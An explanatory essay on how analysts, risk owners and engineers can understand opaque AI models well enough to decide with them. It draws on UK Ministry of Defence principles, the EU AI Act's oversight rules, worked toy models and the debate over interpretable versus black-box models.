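# Understanding opaque AI models well enough to decide with them: operator knowledge, output audits and the limits of transparency

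## What it means to decide with an opaque model

An opaque model, or black box, is an AI model whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Large language models are opaque, and so are most programs that recognise objects in pictures. People still make decisions based on the outputs of such models and are responsible for the results. For example, an intelligence analyst might be watching aerial footage of a road in which software has drawn a box around one vehicle and labelled it "missile launcher, 0.91", without giving a reason. The analyst has perhaps a few minutes to choose between passing the vehicle on as a possible target and holding it back to ask for a look from another sensor.

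British forces expect to make many more decisions of this sort. Noah Sylvia describes the plans in *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research body in London. The government has pledged more than a billion pounds to connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors", and the analyst is one of the deciders. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) recount an allegation that such a decision went wrong in the Iran war, when a US strike on a school relied on out-of-date data. Reportedly, an algorithm identified the target and the people overseeing it missed the error. If that account is right, they needed to know how old the data was to prevent the strike, but they did not need to see inside the algorithm.

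### From pixels to a score

To a computer, a grey picture is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. A neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule replaces negative sums with zero:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

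Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant called the bias, and h is the unit's output. A layer of such units works on the picture, a second layer works on the results of the first, and so on. The last step converts one final sum into a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.91. That score is useful as a probability only if a comparison with real cases shows that about nine in ten vehicles with that score are launchers.

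The network's weights start as random numbers, and a training program, not a person, adjusts them using pictures that people have already labelled. For each batch of pictures, the program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have brought the score closer to the label, then changes all the weights accordingly. Repeating this produces a set of weights that reduces the error on those pictures. If most of the launchers in the training pictures happened to stand on snow, weights that respond to snow would also have reduced the error, and no line of code would show this.

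Suppose the analyst had every weight. A picture 200 points wide and 200 high contains 40,000 numbers, so a first layer of 1,000 units, each connected to every point, already has 40 million weights. (Real image networks reuse weights across the picture, but they have many layers.) With a computer, the analyst could repeat the whole calculation and get 0.91 again. This would be a complete account of how the model produced the label, but it would not help the analyst. A reason would identify something about the vehicle, such as the long tube on its back, and support the prediction that covering the tube should lower the score. A single weight doesn't provide such a reason, because it multiplies an unnamed quantity that is itself a blend of thousands of others.

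A model can have learned weights without being opaque. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a screening tool, with weights learned from past records, that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool is a logistic regression: it multiplies each recorded fact by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. Each coefficient belongs to a named variable. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) therefore classes the tool as a "glass box", because auditors can see which variables push a score up. The vehicle detector has no such list of variables, and it takes far too many steps to get from the picture to the score for anyone to keep in mind.

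### Where the opacity comes from

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning, and most later writing on the subject starts from them. The first is secrecy, when a company or state keeps a system's workings to itself. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people affected by code and models cannot read them. The third is the scale and complexity of the models themselves, which even an expert with full access cannot understand.

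An analyst trying to understand a model may face three obstacles at once. The supplier guards its trade secrets and the armed forces classify what they know, the analyst has no training in machine learning, and the network has millions of weights. Each obstacle calls for a different remedy. A contract that gives the buyer access deals with commercial secrecy. Training, or a colleague who knows machine learning, deals with the analyst's lack of skill. Neither helps much with scale, which is what people usually mean when they call a neural network a black box.

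Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell to distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when somebody could understand it but the people at hand cannot, because they lack the skill or because there are too many connections to work through. They may also lack the time. If developers retrain a model every few weeks, a full review may be out of date before the reviewers finish it. A system is opaque in principle when no human, developer or user, can understand it. This can happen because the mathematics behind the system is not yet known, because people cannot connect its layers to any meaning, or because it rewrites its own program while running, so that nobody can say afterwards what code ran. Wood and Rebera conclude that virtually all models trained on large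 datasets are opaque in both ways.

The claim about practice is hard to dispute, but the claim about principle seems too strong. Mathematics that is "not yet" known may become known later. Anyone with access to a network whose weights stay fixed after training can inspect the whole calculation, but people lack a way to describe it in terms they can use. How far researchers can provide one is an empirical question. For an analyst with only minutes, the model is still a black box today, even if a laboratory might explain it after months of work.

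The harm opacity does also depends on what else the person can see. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff whose software flags an unarmed man as a threat. A person reviews the footage, sees that the man has no weapon, and dismisses the alert. If the same software were part of a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, the unforeseen mistake would become an attack that perhaps nobody could halt. The comparison is fair, but the first case is harmless only because the reviewer can check the software's answer by looking. An analyst studying a shape under a camouflage net can't do this. The software is useful there because it detects what people miss, so the analyst's disagreement with it is weak evidence that it is wrong.

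### Transparency, explanation, understanding and audit

Much of the argument about opaque models goes wrong because people use different terms as if they meant the same thing, especially "transparency". *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) shows that in debates on military AI the word covers explainability, interpretability, predictability and reliability. Some governments use it to mean that states should disclose something about how they test their systems, while others mean only that their own commanders should understand what they are using. Marijan calls openness towards a military's own operators "internal" transparency and openness towards outsiders "external", and finds armed forces much readier to commit to the internal kind.

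Transparency concerns what a person can see of a model. A model would be fully transparent if a person could see and follow everything about how it reaches its outputs. An explanation is an account that a person receives. Understanding is something a person has or lacks, and it shows in what they can predict and do. An audit is a planned check of a system against the truth or some other standard. Auditors can examine the inside of the system or carry out an output audit, which uses only the outputs.

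Access to a model does not guarantee understanding. The supplier could hand over all 40 million weights and the analyst might understand the model no better. The software could shade the parts of the picture that did most to raise the score. This would be a post hoc explanation, which a second method produces afterwards and which only approximates the model. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) describes the hope that a suitable explanation might serve as the functional equivalent of transparency when actual transparency is out of reach. Marijan is doubtful, and cites critics who call the result "ersatz understanding". The shading could mislead the analyst, because a shaded tube looks like a reason for the score even if the network was mostly responding to the snow.

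An analyst who has never seen a model's weights may still know that the software confuses pipe lorries with launchers when the sun is low. If it reports a launcher at dawn on a road to a building site, this analyst will rightly hesitate. The analyst has functional understanding, which is knowledge of what a system is for, when it works, when it fails and what a failure looks like. A person can have a good deal of this without any mechanistic understanding, which is knowledge of the internal parts and steps that produce the behaviour. Someone did have to discover the problem with pipe lorries, most likely by running the software on footage where the truth was known, and someone had to tell the analyst, because an audit improves operators' understanding only if its findings reach them.

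### The 2022 principle

The UK Ministry of Defence addressed the problem in June 2022, when it adopted five ethical principles for AI after more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. The principles appear in an annex to its *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) and apply to everything from back-office software to weapons. Under the third, "Understanding", AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in the means for this. What the principle requires in practice depends almost entirely on the meaning of "appropriately" and "relevant", which the accompanying text partly explains.

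Staff must understand the systems they operate and work alongside at a level that suits their context. How much each person needs to know to act ethically depends on their role and the system, so the Ministry sets no single standard. An analyst, the officer who acts on the analyst's report and the engineer who maintains the software may each need a different level of understanding.

The Ministry then lists what a person might have to know: the general characteristics, benefits and limitations of AI; the purposes of the particular system; the correct environment for its use, including situations in which nobody should use it; and the system's performance and "potential fail states", the ways in which it can go wrong. These are all matters of functional understanding, and the Ministry does not ask that the user know how the system reaches its outputs. It says only that understanding "may include"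 or "may require" these items, but it firmly requires people to be trained and competent to operate or understand their tools.

The passage on audit matters most for opaque models. The Ministry wants to be able to verify that its systems work as intended, and concedes that some machine learning systems are black boxes and difficult to explain fully. It still requires an audit of "either the systems or their outputs", to a level that satisfies the people who are formally responsible and accountable. The word "or" allows the Ministry to accept a system that nobody has examined from the inside, provided that the checks on its outputs are good enough. Those responsible decide what is good enough, but the principle sets no standard, so a demanding official and a lenient one could follow it and still reach opposite conclusions from the same test report. The Ministry adds that mechanisms to interpret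 and understand its systems must be an explicit part of design throughout their life, so it has not given up on examining them from the inside.

The last part of the principle covers suppliers, allied forces and civilians. Here the Ministry calls absolute transparency about the workings of each system "neither desirable nor practicable", without spelling out why. The black-box problem readily explains "not practicable", but the claim that such transparency is undesirable would hold even for a model simple enough to read. Marijan gives the usual argument for that claim, which is that openness about how a system functions may show an enemy how to poison its data or interfere with its operation. The Ministry instead offers the public as much openness as national security allows about what its systems do, how it intends to use them and how it tries to ensure good results. Civilians cannot check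 much with that information, but offering it is consistent with the rest of the principle, which puts knowledge of what a system does ahead of knowledge of how it does it.

### How the 2024 directive reads it

Such general principles need specific rules, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive for all its staff. The directive covers the vehicle detector, because paragraph 11 lists object detection and identification software for surveillance as a case to which it applies. Paragraphs 59 to 65 deal with understanding.

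In paragraph 59, the Ministry says that understanding comes from a combination of transparency and explainability. But in paragraph 60 it acknowledges that explaining in human terms how a machine learning system reached a particular decision can be "difficult or impossible", even if designers and operators know very well how the system is designed and trained and how it uses its weights. That is a fair description of designers, but few analysts will know how a system uses its weights. On this view, the system's performance is what matters, so testing and evaluation become critically important. The Ministry may be unable to explain any single operation, but it can know the overall level of risk and use that to judge whether the system is effective, safe and worth using.

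This is a reasonable position, and people rely on many things in the same way, but it answers the risk owner's question better than the analyst's. The risk owner formally approves the system and answers for its risks. Suppose testers find that of every 100 vehicles the software flags as launchers, 95 are launchers. The risk owner can then expect about 50 mistakes in 1,000 flags and weigh the harm they could do against the benefit of the rest. The analyst, who has a single flag to judge, learns only that the software is usually right, not whether this vehicle is one of the mistakes. If most of the mistakes were pipe lorries at dawn, the analyst would need to know that, and the overall figure doesn't show it. The figure also holds only as long as the footage resembles the footage in the test.

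The 2022 text mentioned fail states, so it came closer to what the analyst needs than paragraph 60 does. The Ministry partly makes up for this in paragraph 61, which requires teams to identify every group that deals with a system and work out what level of understanding each one needs. Under paragraph 62, not everyone has to know every aspect of design or operation, and explanations should suit their audience. Under paragraph 63, teams should set up mechanisms for understanding throughout the system's life and, at the very least, make people aware that it contains AI. Paragraph 64 allows for secrecy. Teams must take security, privacy and intellectual property into account, and where they cannot give full visibility, they should find another route to sufficient understanding. Under paragraph 65, people should also understand how connected systems behave together. For a detector that feeds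 a targeting network, this may be the most demanding of the seven paragraphs.

The Ministry defines "must" as compulsory and "should" as recommended good practice. In these paragraphs, teams must analyse who needs to understand what, but the mechanisms for giving people that understanding are only recommended. This is so although the 2022 text had made them a "must" and the directive quotes the headline of the principle word for word. A team could therefore establish exactly what the analyst needs to know, fail to provide it, and still comply with the letter of paragraph 63.

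Outsiders cannot easily tell how teams apply all this. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence called the directive its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely, but Part 2, the guidance on carrying it out, is not open to the general public, according to the *Supporting Resources* card of a discussion tool made with the Ministry's own laboratory. The policy is also under revision. *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), from the Ministry's Ethics Advisory Panel, records that officials saw the revision as an opportunity to reaffirm the ethical principles. In June 2026 the department's leaders promised a new strategic approach in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) and undertook to develop the legal and ethical framework. They also said they would encourage all personnel to use AI, which will put many more people in the analyst's position.

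### Two questions the principle leaves open

Marijan asks whether a commander has to know how each node of a system connects to the others, and how well an operator must understand a system to be clearly accountable for an AI-assisted action. The Ministry's answer in paragraph 61 is a level of understanding "sufficient for their responsible development and use". That is true but nearly circular, because it leaves open what responsible use of a given system requires. The level needed depends on who makes which decision, how quickly, and with what other evidence available.

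The other question is when an audit of outputs is enough. The Ministry allows one to replace an audit of the system but gives no rule for when. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, warns that some failures come to light only when auditors examine a model's internal behaviour, so a failure rate measured from outputs is a lower bound on the real one. The warning applies well beyond law. The risk owner can reject the detector for failing too often on test footage without examining its internal behaviour. But if it rarely fails, the risk owner still has to judge what the footage left out, and whether anything short of that examination would reveal it.

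## Deciding what each person needs to understand

The Ministry of Defence leaves each team to work out what its people must understand. A team can start from the decisions each person makes. A fact about a system matters to a person if knowing it could change one of those decisions, and for most people, most facts about a neural network could not.

A team can apply the test role by role. For each role, the team lists the decisions the person makes with the system, along with the time and other evidence available for each. It then notes the errors the person could catch or cause in each decision and works out what they would need to know to avoid each error. Finally, it designs a task that someone without that knowledge would fail.

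The analyst watching the road can pass a flagged vehicle on, hold it back or ask for a look from another sensor. To catch a pipe lorry that the software has labelled a launcher, the analyst has to know when the software confuses the two. To avoid dismissing a correct flag because the shape under the net looks like nothing in particular, they have to know where the software outperforms people. They also have to know the age of the picture, because nothing else would reveal that they were passing on a correct label from last week's footage.

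A breakdown by conditions makes the earlier success rate of 95% more useful to the analyst. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 flags came at dawn on roads to building sites, and that 40 of the 50 mistakes were among those. Then the software was right on 60 of those 100 flags and on 890 of the other 900, or about 99%. An analyst who knows this will ask for another sensor at dawn on those roads. The analyst needs P(launcher | flag, conditions) rather than P(launcher | flag), and the conditions must be ones the analyst can see. If the mistakes came from a fault in how the camera compresses pictures, the breakdown would help an engineer but not the analyst.

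### Four roles and their questions

The philosopher Carlos Zednik argued in 2019 that a system is opaque to particular people, because people in different roles lack different knowledge about it. Zednik's framework, adapted from David Marr's scheme for explaining vision, distinguishes four questions about a system. The "what" question is about which outputs follow from which inputs. The "why" question is about which feature of the world the output depends on, such as a tube or a patch of snow. The "how" question is about the steps from input to output, and the "where" question is about where in the network or the hardware each step happens. In this framework, operators mostly ask what, the people affected and outside examiners ask why, and the system's creators ask how and where.

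The table applies both ideas to the vehicle detector. The person affected is the driver of a pipe lorry.

| Role | Decisions | Questions the person must be able to answer | Proof of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the analyst) | Pass on, hold back, ask for another sensor | In which conditions that I can see does the detector mislabel vehicles? When should I stop relying on it? | Picks out the wrong flags on fresh footage with known answers, and stops when the footage leaves the tested conditions |
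| Risk owner | Approve, restrict, withdraw | How many errors of each kind should we expect, what harm would they do, and what did the tests leave out? | Finds the gap that a colleague has planted in a test report, and can name the events that would end the approval |
| Engineer | Change, retrain, go back to an earlier version | What in the picture produces this error, and what would remove it? | Predicts how the score will move when the picture changes, then makes a repair that works on new pictures |
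| Person affected (the driver) | Complain, seek a correction or compensation | Did software take part, what did it take my lorry for, and who can put it right? | Can state the mistake in a complaint that reaches somebody with the power to act |

Each test of understanding is a task because an analyst can recite a list of failure modes and still miss one on the screen. The driver doesn't have to prove any understanding, but the organisation has to show that the driver could learn enough to contest the mistake. The driver knows what the lorry was carrying, and that information would have corrected the error at once. In war this knowledge usually comes too late, so the analyst and the risk owner have to catch more errors.

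Real organisations divide these roles further. Wood and Rebera point out that a senior commander may decide to send an opaque system to a unit based on a general understanding of what the system and the unit can do. The unit's leader has to know which team members know the system best.

### The case for prediction

According to Zednik, operators need answers to what-questions. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that they seldom need more. Explanations help the engineers who design a system and the troubleshooters who examine it after it goes wrong. The soldier who deploys it needs to know when it will work and when it won't. Armed forces have used autonomous weapons, including missiles that home in on radar signals, on that basis for decades. Crews learn in training what makes these weapons go wrong, without having to learn how to design or repair them.

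Wood's argument about opaque AI depends on when someone could use an explanation. If a weapon works without human supervision, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. One given beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and light in which the weapon might encounter a target, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. If a human can intervene, a short explanation may omit the factor that caused the mistake, and a full one may take too long to read in combat. Wood also fears that commanders will treat explainability as a formality, or assume that anybody with general training can run an explainable system.

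The point about time is convincing for a missile crew with seconds to act, weaker for an analyst with several minutes, and hardly applies to a doctor or a benefits official with a day. The fear about commanders is plausible, but Wood argues for it without giving evidence that commanders behave this way.

Wood's example of a good operator is the handler of a combat dog. Nobody can look into the dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it knows when it will obey and when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in a family dog called Buddy, from idle curiosity to the pursuit of food that Buddy knows is there, and several call for different responses. A stranger could read in a written guide that the food sniff is faster and more frantic, but wouldn't know Buddy's other sniffs well enough to compare. An animal psychologist may be better than the handler at explaining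 dogs in general but worse at predicting what this dog will do.

Wood gives the USS Vincennes as an example of failed teamwork. The American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter, and Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. The system was not opaque in principle, and engineers could have made it explainable without fixing any of those faults. The case is good evidence that explainability doesn't guarantee a sound decision, but weaker evidence that operators of a neural network can do without explanations, because the ship's combat system wasn't a neural network.

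### What a handler has to know

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood describes what handling would involve. Future handlers would join the system's training, where they would learn what data it learns from, watch it make mistakes and see how developers correct them. They would also try to trick or break it to learn its limits first-hand. After a mission, they would help technicians trace faults and have a say in any retraining. In the field, they could refuse to use the system, and they would be responsible for what it does when they use it.

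This is a demanding kind of functional understanding. Someone who knows which pictures a network learned from already has part of an answer to Zednik's why-question. Most analysts don't have that knowledge, because they receive finished software and a list of instructions. An organisation that buys a detector and hands it to people who have never seen it fail can therefore take little reassurance from Wood's argument.

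*AI, Trust, and Teaming* also describes where the comparison with dogs fails. A dog's mistake usually involves one dog on one occasion, but a flaw in networked software can appear on many platforms at once. Software errs because of bad or poisoned data or electronic attack, rather than from fear or frenzy as dogs do, and a score of 0.91 looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Soldiers can also grow too fond of a machine. One ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

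A handler works with the same dog from month to month, but developers may replace a network every few weeks, and a feel for the old version may mislead its operator about the new one. Operators also need to find out about errors to develop a feel for them, and an analyst who reports vehicles up the chain may never hear which ones were launchers. Wood concedes in a footnote to *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that trust based on familiarity may not lead directly to good prediction, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. The concession is significant because the comparison between the handler and the psychologist relied mostly on familiarity.

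Wood and Rebera propose that the default should be not to deploy an opaque system. Under their rule, people should not deploy one without at least a minimal understanding of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how severe these could be. People with some understanding should set limits to match, for example on the area and hours of use. An organisation could adopt this rule now, since it ties how widely a system may be used to how well its users understand it.

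Their account of when to make an exception is less convincing. They treat judgement as a resource that fatigue drains and rest restores, and would let a commander hand tasks to an opaque system only when judgement would otherwise run out. On a scale from 100 to 0, a commander who has delegated correctly should end the day close to 0. But that commander would have almost no judgement left if the system did something unexpected, which is when using an opaque system takes the most judgement.

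### How predictability and understandability come apart

Everything so far assumes that operators can predict a system they don't understand. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes predictability from understandability and asks how much of each a given use requires. In a passage that Wood quotes, Holland Michel imagines a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. The drone may be technically predictable, in that it performs reliably, but its operators can't know what it will do because they don't know what it will find. Holland Michel calls this operational unpredictability and argues that every autonomous system has some.

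Understanding the drone's software perfectly would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from not knowing the tunnels. Conversely, on a familiar road, the analyst may predict the detector's errors very well without knowing how it produces a score. Understanding how a system works therefore doesn't guarantee being able to predict its behavior, or vice versa, and a buyer who asks for one may not get both.

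Wood replies that a soldier sent into the tunnels would be unpredictable in the same way. It is more useful to ask what the drone will do in a given situation, such as when it meets a blocked passage, and testing can often answer that. But tests cover only inputs that resemble those somebody has tried, so the operator has to extrapolate to any others.

### The case for reasons

On the opposing view, a responsible person needs a reason that concerns this particular vehicle, and the general reliability of the software's flags does not provide one. An analyst who passes on a flagged vehicle because 95 flags in 100 are right cannot say what makes it a launcher. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* argues that if nobody can reconstruct why a system selected a target, commanders cannot exercise the "reasonable judgment" that the law of war requires. This is a serious objection when the commander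 has only the software's label, but it goes too far when other evidence exists. A second sensor that shows the launch tube, for example, gives the commander a reason to identify the vehicle as a launcher.

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, makes a more moderate argument. Its *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues that opacity hinders users' understanding, and therefore their ability to predict outcomes and be accountable for them. In a podcast, the group says that users need sufficient understanding because without it they lose predictability. Like Wood, Article 36 values understanding for the predictions it makes possible, so their positions are closer than they first appear.

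The link to accountability rests on an idea philosophers have held since Aristotle, that people are responsible for an act only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. The second requirement, called the knowledge condition, covers what the act is, what is likely to follow from it and why that matters morally. A nurse who injects poison from a vial that the pharmacy mislabelled is not to blame, but a nurse who didn't read the label is, because that nurse should have known. Neither needs to know how the poison acts on the body. Similarly, to meet the knowledge condition, the analyst needs to know that a flag can be wrong, in what circumstances, and what may happen to the people in the vehicle. Functional understanding can be enough for this.

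The condition causes trouble when the system makes a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. Wood would have the handler answer for it, as a dog's handler does. The handler must then report the mistake and prevent a repetition, but isn't to blame for something they had no way of knowing. The risk owner may deserve blame if they knew that nobody had tested the detector in such conditions and approved it anyway, because they chose to run that risk. This is why the risk owner in the table has to know what the tests left out.

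Many people in the debate on autonomous weapons express the same concern by demanding meaningful human control. The Washington think tank CNAS (2014) reported UNIDIR's conclusion that the concept includes both predictability and human intent. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the morally relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The reason for treating a vehicle as a target is that it is a launcher. A detector that had learned to respond to snow could pass its tests and still fail the tracking condition, because its correct answers would depend on snow rather than on the presence of a launcher. Somebody has to rule this out, but it need not be the analyst, since tracking depends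 on how the system works and not on what the operator knows.

Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and who recognises that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. An organisation can fail to meet this requirement even when it has many knowledgeable people. For example, the analyst may know about the lorries at dawn and the engineer about the snow, while the risk owner who signs the approval knows about neither.

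### A good operator in the first snow

Suppose the analyst has worked with the detector all summer and predicts its errors well. Then it snows. A toy model with two inputs shows what could happen. Let t measure how much a vehicle's load looks like a launch tube, from 0 to 1, and let s be 1 if there is snow and 0 if there is none. The model computes

z = 5t + 3s − 3

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and gives these scores:

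| Vehicle | t | Score without snow | Score with snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Lorry carrying pipes | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

In the snow, the lorry scores 0.88, the same as launchers did all summer. The analyst has learned from hundreds of vehicles that 0.88 means a launcher, and that experience now leads them to mistake the lorry for one.

Wood's answer, in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, is that people who really know a system also know that they cannot be sure how it will behave in a new environment. An analyst with that attitude would ask for another sensor as soon as the snow fell, and no harm would follow. But the analyst has to notice that the situation is new in a way that matters, and a change in the camera's settings is harder to notice than snow. An analyst who is only generally cautious also won't know whether to expect the software to flag false launchers or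 miss real ones. If the analyst sends every flag to another sensor all winter, the software is of little use.

Anyone who knew about the 3 in front of s could have predicted the false launchers in July. This is the best argument for wanting more than prediction from experience, because knowing what an output depends on helps with cases nobody has tried. A real network has no such number to read off, but an engineer could still find the dependence by adding snow to summer pictures and watching the scores, which takes days rather than minutes. That experiment uses only inputs and outputs, so explaining why a model gave an output doesn't always require looking inside it.

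Once the engineer has found the problem, the analyst can rely on a one-line warning to expect lorries with pipes to score like launchers in snow. Wood is therefore right about the form an operator's knowledge should take. The critics are also right that somebody has to ask why the model scores as it does before the system goes into use, because otherwise the warnings will cover only failures that have already happened. Even then, some dependences will remain undiscovered. Functional understanding is enough for an operator who can recognise untested conditions and has a safe alternative and time to use it. If there is no alternative, training the operator better will not solve the problem, and the risk owner has to decide whether to use the system there at all.

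### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union has put a requirement of this sort into law. Its AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't cover the vehicle detector, but it does cover "high-risk" civilian systems such as software that screens job applicants. The text in European Commission's *Article 14* obliges the provider to supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

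- properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

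The knowledge on this list is functional. An overseer may need some explanation to interpret an output, but is not required to know the network's internal steps. The last two items are powers, included because an overseer who spots an error needs the authority to act on it.

The 2021 draft went further and would have had overseers "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) records. The final text has "properly understand" and adds "relevant". The change is sensible, since nobody fully understands the limitations of an opaque model. But "properly" is as vague as the British "appropriately", which makes compliance hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with such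 requirements. Inspectors can confirm that a manual describes the limitations, but to find out whether an overseer understands them, they would need something like the proofs in the table.

The rules for high-risk systems do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as the recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Some overseers may therefore work for years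 with systems whose makers never had to comply with Article 14.

The same regulation, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. This duty covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. Employers previously had to ensure that these staff were sufficiently AI literate. Now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

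## Choosing between an opaque model and an interpretable one

Once a team has worked out what each person must understand, its choice of model can make that easier or harder. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow the calculation behind each output, as auditors can with Allegheny County's list of coefficients. If such a model works well enough for the task, an engineer can see what a score depends on without running an experiment with added snow. The team should choose between the two kinds of model before it buys or builds anything, because an organisation that has paid for an opaque system and trained its staff on it has little reason to look for a simpler one.

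The choice depends on how much less accurate the interpretable model would be, how easily people could find the errors in each model, and what reasons the organisation owes to the people it makes decisions about.

### Where interpretable models keep up

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that the most accurate models are the hardest to follow, at least for structured data, though many engineers assume it is true. Structured data consists of tables in which each row is a case and each column is a meaningful fact, such as a person's age or number of past arrests.

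One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups of people and no arrest for anyone else:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences;
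- people of any age with more than three past offences.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the two make similar proportions of correct and mistaken predictions.

The three rules look like something a clerk might have thought up, but a program found them by searching for the list that minimises

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Short lists also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, a form with 130 answers has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake.

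However, this comparison is weak evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without machine learning, and Rudin notes that it would be an interpretable model if the company published it. In Burrell's terms, its opacity comes from secrecy rather than complexity.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues ran a fairer test. They compared several methods on two tasks: predicting which of 4,352 pneumonia patients would die, and which of 100,823 discharged patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died (or returned) than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

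| Method | Can a person follow it? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes, term by term | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model has one term for each fact about the patient, plus terms for a few pairs of facts:

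log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve that the program fits to the data and a doctor can look at. The curve for age is flat up to 50 and climbs quickly between 66 and 90. The model adds up the terms and converts the total into a risk with the same formula as in the snow example. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Logistic regression came last in the pneumonia test, even though medical experts had helped it by dividing age into ten ranges.

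On both tasks, the additive model did about as well as the best opaque method, while logistic regression fell about 0.03 behind on readmissions. The gap was larger on a different set of pneumonia data in the 1990s, where logistic regression scored 0.77 and a neural network scored 0.86. So a team that tries only the most familiar interpretable method may conclude that it needs a black box when it doesn't. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, states flatly that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability no longer holds for tabular data. In 2018 the organisers of a contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted just as well, and that one of them won a prize.

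Rudin explains such results by arguing that limited data rarely single out one best model. Many quite different models are usually almost equally accurate, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that people can follow at least one. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular problem has such a model. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) warn in *Justifiability and AI* that an equally good simple model can be very hard to find and may sometimes not exist.

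These results may not carry over to other teams, because Rudin and Caruana both build interpretable models for a living, and a team without their skills may get worse ones. A model described as "interpretable" can also be too large to read in full. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so nobody will read all of it. Caruana and colleagues show that a doctor can read the terms that matter most for one patient. For a patient whose predicted chance of returning was 93%, a long record of recent hospital stays was at the top of the list. That is useful to the doctor, but a dangerous term that affects few patients could go unread among the thousands of others.

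### Where they fall behind

Opaque models do perform better than interpretable ones on images and text. A short list of rules about the brightness of individual pixels would be useless, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, unlike a column headed "age" in a table. Grote (2023) observes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that practically all recent breakthroughs in medical imaging rest on deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and doubts that regression models or decision trees could match them. The difference is even greater for text, since no list of rules or coefficients can summarise a report the way a large language model does.

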